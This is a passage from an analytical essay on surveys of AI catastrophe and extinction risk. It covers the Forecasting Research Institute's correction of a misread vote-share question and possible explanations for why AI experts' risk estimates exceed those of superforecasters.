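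The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 15% chance by 2100 and attributes about two thirds of the risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. In their written explanations, some panelists argued that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and others doubted this.

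LEAP's first report misstated its respondents' forecasts. FRI wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, but the question described three scenarios and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the closest to reality at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, whose post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* had criticised the choice of scenarios, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure of a win.

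Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to do so if it doesn't. Then:

expected vote share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The vote share is sure to match *p* only if the panel will be unanimous either way, so that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 5% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it comes and 20% to think it has come even if it hasn't. That expert would answer 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, or 23%.

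FRI accepted the criticism and changed the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake doesn't affect the catastrophe questions, where FRI asked for likelihoods directly. But the 23% and 28% are not suitable weights for combining the panel's rapid and slow forecasts into one overall risk.

### What the gap between experts and superforecasters shows

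In the XPT, AI experts and superforecasters had the same definitions, answer format and months to think, so wording alone can't explain why the experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. The difference must come from the people in each group, or from the wording affecting one group more than the other.

Superforecasters may be better than experts at expressing small probabilities. The two groups' forecasts of extinction from natural causes matched, which counts against this explanation, and Karger infers from the match that experts don't exaggerate every risk. But both groups could base those forecasts on past frequencies, and nothing similar exists for AI. Evidence on nuclear war is also thin, and there the experts' estimate was again far higher, at 0.5% against the superforecasters' 0.07%.

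Participants who gave one risk a high probability also tended to give the others high probabilities. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief that the world is fragile or resilient. Participants may also use numbers differently, with some writing 1% for the same degree of doubt that others express as 0.01%. The XPT can't distinguish between these explanations.

Superforecasters are known for their accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as who will win an election or how much gold will cost. They have no track record on extinction and cannot acquire one. Their recent record on AI is poor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions have resolved. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts.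 The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

This is a weak reason to discount the superforecasters' low estimates. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, including those on climate technology and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-run risks.

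By contrast, the participants who did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, gave lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among the top five experts. But five experts is a very small group, and Hadshar adds that the superforecasters' advantage in this scoring came from predicting each other. That may only show that they know each other well.

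Self-selection affected both groups. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were real, so their group's 0.38% estimate may be too high for superforecasters as a whole. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them, which would make the experts' 3% estimate too low. But the experts' ties to effective altruism would push it up. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample and notes that Grace's surveys, which start from a defined list of authors, don't have this weakness.

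The superforecasters' estimate is also very weak evidence about nonresponse in the ESPAI. The superforecasters were not among the AI researchers who did not respond, so their 0.38% cannot stand in for what that missing 85% believe. The gap between experts and superforecasters also cannot reveal an error that both groups share. If asking for percentages made everyone's answers ten times too high, the experts' estimate would still be eight times the superforecasters'.

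The XPT shows that experts' median estimate can be a few percent even when they have months to consider a precise question. The typical ESPAI respondent might not stay at 5% after the same process, because experts who volunteer for a four-month tournament on existential risk have usually thought about the subject before. Karger said that because participants' forecasts had changed so little, FRI would survey experts for its next study, on nuclear risk, instead of bringing them together for another long discussion.
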